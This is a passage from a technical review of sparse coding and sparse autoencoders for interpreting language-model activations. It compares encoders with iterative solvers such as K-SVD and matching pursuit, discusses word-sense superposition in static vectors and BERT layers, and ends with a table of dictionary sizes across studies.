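1. When feature j is active alone, its own score must be 1, and ReLU must turn all the other scores into zero. So Gⱼⱼ = 1, and every other Gᵢⱼ is zero or negative.
2. When i and j are active together, the score of i is 1 + Gᵢⱼ. This must equal 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
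3. G is therefore the identity matrix, which has rank m. But G is the product of an m × n matrix and an n × m matrix, so its rank is at most n, which is smaller than m. This is a contradiction.

As in the earlier three-direction example, an offset does not help when features vary in strength, because the offset must be zero for the encoder to output 1 at strength 1 and 2 at strength 2. The same argument applies to JumpReLU and TopK encoders, because both leave an active feature's score unchanged.

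Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related result for noisy vectors whose features are either on or off. If a feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum of the inputs gives the correct probability that the feature is on. This is because the evidence for one feature depends on how well the other already explains the input.

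O'Neill and colleagues' worst-case theorem shows that the encoder gets at least one code wrong, but not how many or by how much. They note that earlier work proved one-layer autoencoders recover most randomly drawn codes if their weights start close enough to the true dictionary. The theorem also doesn't cover encoders with several layers or steps. Experiments are therefore needed to measure the loss in practice.

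### Measuring the loss on artificial data

O'Neill and colleagues generated vectors from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They compared four ways to compute codes: a one-layer encoder, an MLP encoder with a hidden layer, sparse coding with an iterative solver, and the same kind of solver applied to a trained autoencoder's dictionary. They scored each method by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs every learned feature with a true one and averages the correlations. An MCC of 1 means perfect recovery.

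Two tests isolate the encoder. In the first, which trained the encoders directly on the true codes, the widest MLP reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. The second test supplied the true dictionary but not the codes. The MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder, and the solver scored highest.

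The result changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the other methods, and its dictionary was about 10% better than the autoencoder's. But a solver applied to the autoencoder's dictionary did no better than the autoencoder's own encoder, so much of the harm evidently happened during training. Gradient descent fits each direction to the codes the encoder supplies, so wrong codes lead to wrong directions that a better solver cannot fix afterwards.

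These data were simple, with uncorrelated features and constant sparsity, and O'Neill and colleagues describe their implementations as basic. In a variant where some features were much more common than others, sparse coding still performed best, but by a smaller margin.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests whether the encoder just needs more data. On artificial vectors with 100 features in 47 dimensions, dictionary learning with FISTA improved from an MCC of about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training vectors. The autoencoder did not catch up however many vectors it had. The result may also be relevant to Bricken and colleagues' remark about overfitting. A method whose codes are not constrained by an encoder can fit a small sample with the wrong dictionary, and in this experiment more data fixed the problem.

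### Replacing the encoder after training

The simplest way to see what the encoder loses on a real model is to keep the autoencoder's dictionary and compute the codes with an iterative solver instead. O'Neill and colleagues credit this method, called inference-time optimization, to a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. It adds computation only when computing codes, not during training.

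*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit on two language models. This raised the share of the model's predictive performance that survives reconstruction by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. Both gains were measured on a heavily compressed dictionary, with 293 times fewer learned values than an ordinary one. The encoder lost most where the compression was strongest, so the gain on an ordinary dictionary is probably smaller.

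Better reconstruction does not make the codes more reproducible. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained autoencoders with 4,096 features and an L0 of 40 on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. They repeated the training with different random seeds, matched the features of each pair of runs, and measured the overlap between the sets of features active on the same input. For TopK autoencoders, the overlap was 0.40 with the trained encoders and 0.35 with orthogonal matching pursuit on the same dictionaries. The overlap was also lower with the solver for the other three designs they tested.

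On artificial data, the solver usually helped. For autoencoders with signed features, it raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91. Nelson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the dictionaries. If some directions in a dictionary are close to sums of others, several codes fit almost equally well, and small differences between two runs can determine which one the solver returns.

### Whether stronger encoders find worse features

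O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on GPT-2 Small's residual stream activations for 406 million tokens of web text, using dictionaries of 16,896 features. GPT-4o described each of 500 random features per method, and a second instance used each description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The F1 score measures the accuracy of these predictions, with a maximum of 1.

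| Encoder | Normalised reconstruction error | Average L0 | Features never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP with 8,448 hidden units | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring values below 0.00001 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder is more powerful than the one-layer encoder, and its features were easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that simple encoders are not necessary for interpretability, but they cannot explain the MLP's advantage and say their solver was not tuned for a problem of this size. The solver's codes were also much sparser, so its F1 score is not directly comparable with the others. Bricken and colleagues were concerned with whether the network uses a feature, which an accurate description does not show.

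The strongest evidence against powerful encoders comes from the matching pursuit autoencoder (MP-SAE), which Costa, Fel and colleagues introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). It has no encoder weights and computes each code by plain matching pursuit, without refitting earlier coefficients. Training adjusts the dictionary through all the steps. Each residual is perpendicular to the feature just chosen, and the reconstruction error never increases between steps. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), matching pursuit can find the right features even when some directions overlap heavily, as long as the overlaps stay within small groups.

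*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested MP-SAEs on artificial activations designed to resemble those of a language model. The activations combined 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features were correlated, and others depended on a parent feature. Each autoencoder had 4,096 features and trained on 200 million samples. The MP-SAE reconstructed the activations better than every other design but recovered the true features poorly. Reducing the number of dimensions, which forces the features to overlap more, improved its reconstruction and worsened its recovery of the true features.

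Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the MP-SAE exploits accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. Bricken and colleagues worried that a solver might find real features that the network cannot use, whereas here the solver fits noise. The result also differs from that of O'Neill and colleagues, whose solver recovered features better than the autoencoder. One likely reason is dictionary size. When the dictionary has a quarter as many features as the data contain, a solver has to rebuild the missing ones from combinations of those it has, and a more flexible search finds more such combinations. Dictionaries for real language models are probably too small as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that MP-SAEs trained on language models also reconstruct well but score poorly on other tests.

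Nelson and colleagues made a milder change and found a similar split between artificial data and a language model. They gave their autoencoder an encoder with five learned steps, in the style of Gregor and LeCun. On artificial data with randomly drawn directions, the reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001, and two training runs gave almost identical codes. On Pythia-160M, the error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between the active features of two runs also fell, from 0.53 to 0.38. They suspect that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, not the encoder's power.

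### K-SVD on language model activations

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, a paper first circulated in 2025, tested the classic approach directly by making K-SVD fast enough for language models. Their method keeps the alternation between matching pursuit and column-by-column dictionary updates but changes how a computer carries it out:

- It computes the inner products of all pairs of features in advance. When matching pursuit subtracts a chosen feature, every other feature's score changes by a known amount, so the algorithm updates the scores with a simple vector addition.
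- It updates many columns in parallel, while the original algorithm updates them one after another.
- It replaces the singular value decomposition with an eigenvector problem whose size depends on the dimension of the activations and not on how many there are.
- It works through the data in batches of 65,536 activations.

Valentin and colleagues used about 2.6 million 2,304-dimensional activations from Gemma-2-2B. They also applied the method to Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They learned dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 features with L0 values of 20, 40 and 80. The smallest Gemma run, with 4,096 features and an L0 of 20, took about 8 minutes on a machine with 128 parallel workers, which is close to the best case. At an L0 of 80, one batch took 338 seconds instead of about 5, so 40 batches would take nearly four hours. Extrapolating from a smaller problem, they estimate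 that plain K-SVD would take over 30 days for the smallest Gemma run.

They scored the dictionaries on six metrics from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. With 4,096 features on Gemma, DB-KSVD beat the ReLU autoencoder on every metric except automated interpretation and one of the sparse probing results. It was competitive with newer autoencoders on every metric except automated interpretation. Results were similar for Pythia, and for most metrics with 16,384 features. At the larger size, DB-KSVD also did much better than almost all the autoencoders on absorption, which tests whether a specific feature suppresses a general one that should also be active.

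Valentin and colleagues suspect that the weak automated interpretation scores come from coherence. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two of its directions, all of length 1. If it is high, two features are nearly parallel and a solver struggles to tell which one produced a given vector. A solver is certain to recover a code with k active features if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

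The two-direction example has μ = 0.8, so the condition guarantees recovery of only one active feature. Any dictionary with more features than dimensions has some coherence, because its directions cannot all be perpendicular. For Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the lowest possible μ is about 0.014 with 4,096 features and 0.019 with 16,384. The condition then guarantees recovery of at most 36 and 26 active features, respectively, so it cannot guarantee recovery at an L0 of 40 or 80 for any dictionary of either size. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the worst pair.

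With 4,096 features, the DB-KSVD dictionaries had high coherence, especially at low L0, and a noticeable number of features were near-copies of one another. To reduce coherence, Valentin and colleagues borrowed the Matryoshka design from sparse autoencoder research. It splits the features into groups, fits the first group to the activations, and fits each later group to what the earlier ones left unexplained. Coherence fell, and automated interpretation and absorption scores improved, but two other metrics got slightly worse. With 16,384 features, the plain dictionaries already had fairly low coherence, and the Matryoshka version did not clearly improve automated interpretation.

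This pattern fits their explanation but does not prove it. They say they cannot tell whether the improvement comes from better codes or from the dictionary itself. Negative coefficients are another possible cause. About half of DB-KSVD's coefficients are negative in their image experiments, and a feature with both positive and negative coefficients may be harder to describe.

In those image experiments, Valentin and colleagues used matching pursuit to compute the codes for both methods, so only the dictionaries differed. In every comparison, DB-KSVD explained more of the variance and scored slightly higher on automated interpretation, while the autoencoder scored higher on sparse probing. The two kinds of training therefore produce somewhat different dictionaries.

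Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods score alike because both are close to the best possible result for problems of this size. It is safer to conclude only that the one-layer encoder probably does not limit these scores at 4,096 to 16,384 features. Both methods assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, so both would fail if that assumption were false. Similar scores also do not show that either dictionary contains the features the network uses.

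The experiment weakens the argument from scale, because DB-KSVD's error levelled off after about 1.3 million activations, far fewer than Bricken and colleagues' 8 billion. But a feature active on one token in a million would appear about three times in 2.6 million activations and 8,000 times in 8 billion. Valentin and colleagues say it is unclear whether millions of activations are enough.

### Larger dictionaries

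The October 2026 paper by Vafaii and colleagues, including Bruno Olshausen and David Klindt, reports a clear advantage for an iterative method, BeFOND, at larger sizes. BeFOND has no encoder. For each input, it stores a probability that each feature is on and updates these probabilities repeatedly, with explaining away between overlapping features as in Gregor and LeCun's encoder. Its dictionary updates also compensate for rarity, so uncommon features can be learned about as fast as common ones.

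In tests on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 524,000 features, BeFOND beat three kinds of trained autoencoder and another iterative method on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact the model reports about an entity can be changed without changing the others. BeFOND kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other methods mostly levelled off. At the largest size, it matched Google DeepMind's published autoencoders on sparse probing after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the autoencoders.

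If other groups reproduce BeFOND's gains on Gemma, DB-KSVD and the autoencoders may score similarly only with small dictionaries. The evidence so far comes from BeFOND's designers and covers one layer of one small model. BeFOND also changes both the solver and the way the dictionary learns, so we can't attribute all of its gains to better codes. Its largest dictionary is far smaller than the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

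The RAVEL result bears most directly on the worry that solvers are "too strong" and find directions the network cannot use. Changing such directions should have little effect, but changing BeFOND's features altered the intended fact more selectively than changing the autoencoders' features did.

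## One vector per word or one activation per token

GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, has an input table of 50,257 static vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary, and its layers produce new activations whenever it processes text. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) looked for interpretable directions in both the table and the activations using independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the data look least like a bell curve. The table limited them to 50,257 vectors, but for each later layer they sampled one million activations from a collection of documents, and they could have sampled more with more text.

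A table of static word vectors grows only when the vocabulary does. In Subramanian and colleagues' 17,000-word vocabulary, a feature active on 1% of the words has 170 examples. Each vector also summarises every occurrence of its word, so the differences between occurrences are lost before sparse coding starts, whereas activations keep them. Liu and Han measured how much text it takes to activate a direction. In early layers the token itself is often enough, while directions in deeper layers depend on more of the surrounding text.

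The dictionary that Arora and colleagues learned from static vectors contains directions for topics, such as one whose nearest words are "instagram, twitter, facebook" and another with "membrane, mitochondria, cytosol". Grammar appears in it only as a property of single words. For example, the words nearest to one direction, "slapping, pulling, plucking, squeezing", share an ending as well as a topic. A static vector cannot represent a pattern that spans several words of a sentence, such as a list of adjectives or a repeated phrase, but an activation can. Activations can also carry information about the next token, because the model computes its predictions from them.

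### Word senses in a static vector

Arora and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the vector of an ambiguous word is close to the average of the vectors its senses would have, weighted by how often each sense occurs. Their theorem describes a thought experiment. A word w has two senses, which occur f₁ and f₂ times in a corpus. Someone replaces each occurrence by hand with a new token, s₁ or s₂, according to its sense, and then trains vectors for these two tokens while holding all the other vectors fixed. As the corpus grows, the vector of w approaches a vector that satisfies

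v(w) ≈ α·v(s₁) + β·v(s₂), with α = f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and β = f₂/(f₁ + f₂)

Arora and colleagues assume that each window of n words has a "discourse" vector c, which represents what the passage is about and comes from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Given c, the model draws each word independently, choosing word w with probability exp(c·v(w))/Z, where v(w) is the vector for w and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also assume that Z depends only on the length of c. Words whose vectors point the same way as c are therefore likely, and word order does not affect the probabilities.

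The proof has two steps:

1. For each window that contains w, take the average of the vectors of its words, and then average the results over all such windows. One matrix A, the same for every word, turns this overall average into approximately v(w).
2. A fraction α of the windows use w in its first sense and a fraction β in its second. The overall average is therefore α times the first group's average plus β times the second group's. Because A is linear, the same weights apply after the multiplication, which gives the formula.

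For example, suppose "tie" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, 750 times as clothing and 250 times as a drawn match. Suppose also that the separate senses would have the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4). The theorem then predicts the vector

0.75·(4, 0) + 0.25·(0, 4) = (3, 1)

If the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for clothing and (0, 1) for sport, the code is also (3, 1). In a sports newspaper, the same word might occur 250 times as clothing and 750 times as a match, and its vector would be (1, 3). The coefficients therefore depend on the corpus as well as the word. A third sense with ten occurrences among the 1,000 would get a coefficient of about 0.04, too small to distinguish from the reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues ran into this problem when they allowed more than five directions per word and many of the extra directions matched no sense.

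Real text does not follow the assumptions, so they tested the prediction directly. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced every occurrence of either word with an invented word, and trained a vector for it. With 1,000 pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted weighted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was 0.77. Unrelated words are an easy case, because the senses of a real word are often related.

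In a second test, on real words, Arora and colleagues computed a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary database. The cosine between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the word vectors used. For comparison, a random 300-dimensional vector has a cosine of about 0.1 with the closest combination of three others. This supports the claim that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, though it doesn't show whether the weights match how often each sense is used.

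### Atoms of discourse and the line-up test

The theorem does not provide a way to find the sense vectors, since the senses in a corpus of billions of words are unlabeled. Arora and colleagues instead used the roughly 2,000 directions in their dictionary, which they call atoms of discourse. In their model, the discourse vector of a passage about clothing has a large inner product with the vectors of all the words likely to appear there, including the clothing sense of "tie", so it can substitute for that sense's vector.

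The match between atoms and senses is loose. The five atoms for "tie" have the following nearest words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

Two of the atoms concern sport. The last is an error, and Arora and colleagues report that the algorithm often gets the last one or two wrong.

A test modelled on a police line-up measures how well the method finds senses. It uses 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in WordNet. College students described each sense with eight related words. One sense of "bat" is described as "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark", and the description of another contains "hitting ball game match cricket". Each line-up mixes the true senses of a word with senses of other words, 20 in all, and the task is to pick the true ones.

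The algorithm collects the atoms for the word and its inflected forms, then scores every candidate sense by its similarity to each atom. The score also includes the sense's similarity to the word's own vector, because WordNet has far more senses than there are atoms. When the algorithm picked four senses, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Picking four at random would give about 18% and 20%, since a word has 3.5 senses on average. The algorithm did about as well as non-native English speakers among the graduate students who took the same test, who had 7 to 10 years of English. The result shows that static vectors contain a lot of information about senses, but it doesn't test the atoms alone, because the score also uses the word's own vector.

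A list of a word's senses does not show which one a given sentence uses. To account for context, Arora and colleagues combined two quantities for each atom. They used the word's coefficient on the atom as an estimate of how common that sense is, and they measured the atom's similarity to an average of the surrounding word vectors. In a test where people rated the similarity of two words in context, the correlation with the ratings rose from 0.573 for plain GloVe vectors to 0.652. The best earlier method reached 0.657, but it had trained separate vectors for the senses.

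### Two meanings of superposition

Arora and colleagues say that word senses lie "in linear superposition" inside a word vector. Bricken and colleagues use "superposition" to describe a network that represents more features than it has neurons. Both describe a vector as a sum of directions, but a static word vector sums over the contexts in which a word appears, so it can combine senses that never occur together, while an activation sums over the features active in one context.

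Suppose a transformer's activation for "tie" in "he loosened his tie" represents only the clothing sense. Its coefficients on the two sense directions could then be (4, 0), where the zero is for the sport sense. The activation would also contain other features that apply at the same time, perhaps one for a noun after a possessive and another for a scene at the end of a working day. Averaging the two sense coefficients over the 1,000 occurrences of "tie" would give (3, 1) again, the code of the static vector, and averaging the other features would mix them across contexts in the same way.

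A static vector covers every use of a word, so if the word has both a clothing sense and a sport sense, its code should include both. An activation comes from one use of the word in context, so if the sentence is about clothes and the code still mixes the two senses, the network may not yet have settled the word's meaning, or the dictionary or encoder may be at fault.

Arora and colleagues came close to the transformer meaning in one remark. Their experiments suggested that the discourse vector at a typical place in a text is itself a sum of about three or four atoms, so several topics are present at once. They left using this for text analysis to future work.

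### One dictionary for twelve layers of BERT

Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary from the activations of all 12 layers of BERT. This makes layers easy to compare, because a feature has the same direction in each of them. With a separate dictionary per layer, researchers would first have to work out which features correspond. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes the same pooling with a trained encoder.

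For each feature and each layer, Yun and colleagues computed an importance score by averaging the 1,000 largest coefficients. Plotted against depth, the scores form fairly smooth curves. Some peak in the early layers and then decline slowly, and others build up and peak late. The researchers saw no such pattern when they plotted the same score for the raw coordinates of the activations. The score measures only how strongly a feature can be active, so a feature that is strong on 1,000 tokens can score as high as one that is strong on a million.

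Features with early peaks mostly correspond to single meanings of single words. The best example is a feature for "left". At layer 0 its strongest examples include "left wing", "left hand" and "where he left his family". By layer 2 most of them have the sense of leaving or exiting, and by layer 4 all of them do. Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts in which people have marked the part of speech of every word. They used the feature's coefficient at layer 4 as the only input to a classifier that decides whether "left" is a verb:

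| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Classifier on the one coefficient | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

Precision is the share of predicted verbs that are verbs, recall is the share of verbs that the method finds, and F1 combines the two. The dictionary was learned without part-of-speech labels, so the result is good evidence that the feature tracks something real. The comparison with the taggers is less impressive than it looks, because the taggers handle every word, while Yun and colleagues fitted the classifier to labelled examples of just one. They also chose the feature because it looked clean, and the classifier leads fine-tuned BERT by only 0.2 points.

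Features that peak after layer 6 mostly correspond to longer patterns. Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest examples of a feature at several layers and counted how many fit its description:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lists of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| An institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
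| Unit conversions such as "120 °F (49 °C)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

At layers 4 and 6, the unit conversion feature activates on parts of the pattern, such as numbers and parentheses. Dictionaries learned from static word vectors can find African names, since each name is a word, but the other three patterns exist only in running text.

For the longest patterns, Yun and colleagues estimated which words in a passage made a feature active. They replaced random words with a marker for unknown words, recomputed the feature's coefficient each time, and fitted a linear model that gives each position a weight. One feature detects repetition. Its strongest examples at layer 10 include a text in which "can't get you out of my head" appears twice, and the feature seems to be active whatever the repeated words are. Klindt and colleagues suggest it may be related to induction heads, the parts of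 a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Another feature is active at the start of biographies and depends on dates, names, relatives and careers together.

### Edited sentences

A list of strongest examples can mislead, because many descriptions may fit it. Yun and colleagues therefore edited the text for one feature, which they had described as "consecutive adjective". Its original example calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They measured the coefficient at layer 8 after each edit:

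| Text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| A new sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| Three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural, smooth, rock, electronic") | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives replaced by the unknown-word marker | 5.3 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that the coefficient rises as a text gets closer to the pattern. The description also seems incomplete, because the shortened sentence, with only "thrilling" and "silly" left, scores 7.8, while a full list of neutral adjectives scores 6.2. If the feature detected only strings of adjectives, the longer list should score higher. The strongest examples come largely from reviews of films, music and shows, so "opinionated description in a review" may fit better.

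Each edit is a single sentence, so small differences in the table mean little. The test is still stronger than reading examples, because it can show that a description is wrong. A static vector cannot be tested this way, since editing the sentence leaves the vector unchanged. Editing the input does not show whether BERT uses the feature later in its computation. To test that, researchers have to change the activation itself.

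### Which activations later researchers decomposed

Bricken and colleagues decomposed the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer because they saw no way to analyse the model without them. In earlier work they had analysed a one-layer attention-only network by rewriting its equations to eliminate the hidden states. The non-linear function in an MLP makes this impossible, and they call the one-layer model with an MLP the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". The MLP's neurons also gave them a natural baseline to compare with the features.

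The residual stream has no neurons, and researchers have little reason to expect its features to line up with its coordinates. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* gives this as a reason to decompose it. The experiments mainly used the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. One of the resulting features is active only on apostrophes, and two others are active on apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "we'll" and "don't". Removing the first feature mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Sparse coding of static word vectors starts from one vector for the apostrophe, so it could not separate these uses or connect them to predictions.

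Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and because they expected the middle of the model to contain interesting, abstract features. They also wanted to reduce what they call cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each contribute part of one feature. An autoencoder trained on one MLP's output would receive only that layer's part, while the residual stream contains the sum of the parts added so far.

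Yun and colleagues had already decomposed the residual stream in 2021, across every layer of BERT. Their reason, that each layer adds to a running sum, was close to the argument about cross-layer superposition. The 2023 study of the Pythia models cites their work and calls its own approach similar. The later studies use a trained encoder and a different kind of model. BERT reads a sentence in both directions, so its activation for "left" can depend on the words that follow. Pythia and Claude predict the next token, so their activation for a token depends only on that token and the text before it.

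In "the bank of the river", the ambiguous word "bank" comes before "river", which settles its meaning. BERT can use "river" when it processes "bank", but a model that reads from left to right cannot. Some failures to separate word senses in left-to-right models therefore come from missing information, whichever method computes the codes.

### Ambiguous words in sparse autoencoders

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built a test from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and "space" as a gap between teeth. They trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small and found the feature with the largest coefficient on the shared word in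 each sentence. A good dictionary should give the same top feature when the meanings match and different ones when they don't.

The top features for "space" differed between the two sentences, and each fitted its context. Minegishi and colleagues passed each feature's direction through the matrix that GPT-2 uses to score next tokens. The feature from the astronaut sentence gave high scores to "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and the other gave high scores to "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". Across the test, accuracy rose with dictionary size up to an expansion factor of about 64, or 49,152 features, and then levelled off.

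The ReLU encoder had the highest F1 score, ahead of JumpReLU and TopK, although researchers had designed the newer encoders to reconstruct better at the same sparsity. Minegishi and colleagues take this as a sign that reconstruction and sparsity are poor guides to whether features capture meaning. However, F1 in this test rises when a dictionary uses the same feature for matching meanings. A dictionary with one "space" feature active in every sense would have perfect recall and 50% precision, giving an F1 of 0.67 without separating any senses. The TopK encoders in this test also kept 96 to 384 features active, more than the 20 to 80 in the DB-KSVD comparison.

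Specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs that get different top features, avoids this problem but has the opposite one. Minegishi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that activates features at random reaches the highest specificity. They found that specificity improved from about the sixth layer onwards, even though reconstruction got worse with depth. This agrees with Yun and colleagues' account of BERT, in which the network separates meanings step by step. Features from attention outputs had higher specificity than those from the MLP or the residual stream but a lower F1, because they also tended to differ when the meanings matched. The test looks only at the strongest feature, which may not be the one that carries the meaning.

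Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked how much of the overlap between two activations comes from the word and how much from the meaning. They took 407 ambiguous words from a corpus with human-labeled senses and compared four kinds of sentence pair: same word and same sense, same word and different sense, synonyms, and unrelated words. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, MLP activations overlapped more for the same word in different senses than for synonyms. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms. The influence of the word form declined with depth, and faster in BERT and ELECTRA, which read in both directions, as one would expect if left-to-right models often have to process a word before reaching the context that shows its sense.

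They then examined published sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and a Pythia model. Of the features active on the ambiguous words, 18% to 36%, depending on the model and layer, had similar coefficients for both senses. Coefficients counted as similar if their averages differed by less than half their standard deviation. The percentages were nearly the same for GPT-2 dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features. This fits the levelling off that Minegishi and colleagues saw at about 49,000 features.

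Ait Hou and Hwa treat these features as a failure of the autoencoders to separate meanings, which is probably right for some of them. But a feature for "this token is the word *bank*" can be a correct part of a code if other features identify the sense. Whether those other features do so matters more than whether a quarter of the active features don't distinguish senses. They accept that neurons that don't distinguish senses probably represent a word before the network has determined its meaning, but argue that researchers should not count such neurons as evidence of superposition.

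Their main example, a GPT-2 feature, does not fit their explanation well. The feature had similar coefficients for both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it represents word form, but a feature active on nearly half of all inputs cannot identify any particular word. It looks more like a general background feature. Its published label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is wrong under either interpretation.

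Training can change how well features separate a word's senses. *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports that an ordinary autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, had a single feature for "cookies" that covered both baking and web browsers. A second autoencoder, trained with an extra penalty on features that can be decomposed into others, had separate features for the two. It also separated the general sense of "flash" from the Adobe software. These are selected cases, so they show that merged senses can be separated, but not how often. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) applied a TopK autoencoder to a search engine's representations of documents and found several features for different meanings of "bank". Some of these features covered the same meaning, just as two of the five atoms for "tie" were about sport.

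### Frequent tokens

In a static table, "the" has one row, just as a rare word does, so it counts once when an algorithm learns the dictionary. Frequent words still affect the result through the vectors. Arora and colleagues found about 100 atoms that either were used by a large number of words or had no words close to them, and discarded them as meaningless. They suspect that their simple model of text cannot explain how grammar and common function words affect which words appear together, and that some atoms absorb what it misses. The matrix A in their theorem has a related effect, shrinking the directions near "with", "as" and "the".

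Activations have the opposite problem, because a random sample of tokens contains each word as often as the text does. "The" is roughly one in twenty English words, so a few hundred million of the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used would come from "the" if their text were typical. A loss that counts every activation equally therefore favors dictionaries that represent common tokens well. The Pythia dictionaries contain features that are active only on "the", only on full stops or only on line breaks, as well as several features for apostrophes.

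Yun and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each activation by 1/√f in the dictionary update, where f is the frequency of its token. The weight is applied before squaring, so each squared error is multiplied by 1/f. A token that occurs 10,000 times and one that occurs ten times therefore both have a total weight of 1. The formula in their appendix applies the weight only to the codes, but their stated aim, an equal contribution from every word, requires weighting the whole error. This weighting gives every word equal influence, as in a static table, while keeping the separate contexts.

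Some tokens also distort a dictionary because their activations are very large. Liu and Han point out that a few token positions in transformers have extremely long vectors. When they scaled every activation to length 1, their algorithm met its strict convergence criterion on 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers, compared with 2 without scaling. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied all activations by the same number, which leaves the unusually long ones just as long relative to the rest.

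Whether it is better to weight every word equally depends on the purpose. The apostrophe features are useful for studying next-token predictions, because "we'll" and "don't" lead to different continuations, and a dictionary is more likely to learn such distinctions for frequent tokens. For someone cataloguing the meanings of rare words, the same features take up space in the dictionary.

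## Dictionary size, sparsity and training data

Dictionaries have grown more than ten-thousandfold in nine years. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues learned 500 to 3,000 features from word vectors. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues learned up to 33,554,432 features from the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. Apostrophe features make up a smaller share of larger dictionaries.

| Work | Numbers per vector | Features | Expansion factor | Active features per vector | Training vectors |
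|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 10 | about 270 | one per word |
| Faruqui and colleagues, global-context vectors | 50 | 500 | 10 | about 10 | one per word |
| Faruqui and colleagues, multilingual vectors | 48 | 960 | 20 | about 67 | one per word |
| Arora and colleagues | 300 | about 2,000 | about 7 | at most 5 | one per word |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 300 | 1,000 | 3.3 | up to about 150 | 17,000 |
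| Bricken and colleagues | 512 | 512 to 131,072 | 1 to 256 | depends on the L1 weight | 8 billion |
| Templeton and colleagues | undisclosed | about 1, 4 and 34 million | undisclosed | fewer than 300 | one pass over the data |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | undisclosed | 16 million | undisclosed | fixed in advance by TopK | 40 billion |
| Valentin and colleagues, Gemma | 2,304 | 4,096 and 16,384 | 1.8 and 7.1 | 20 to 80 | 2.6 million |
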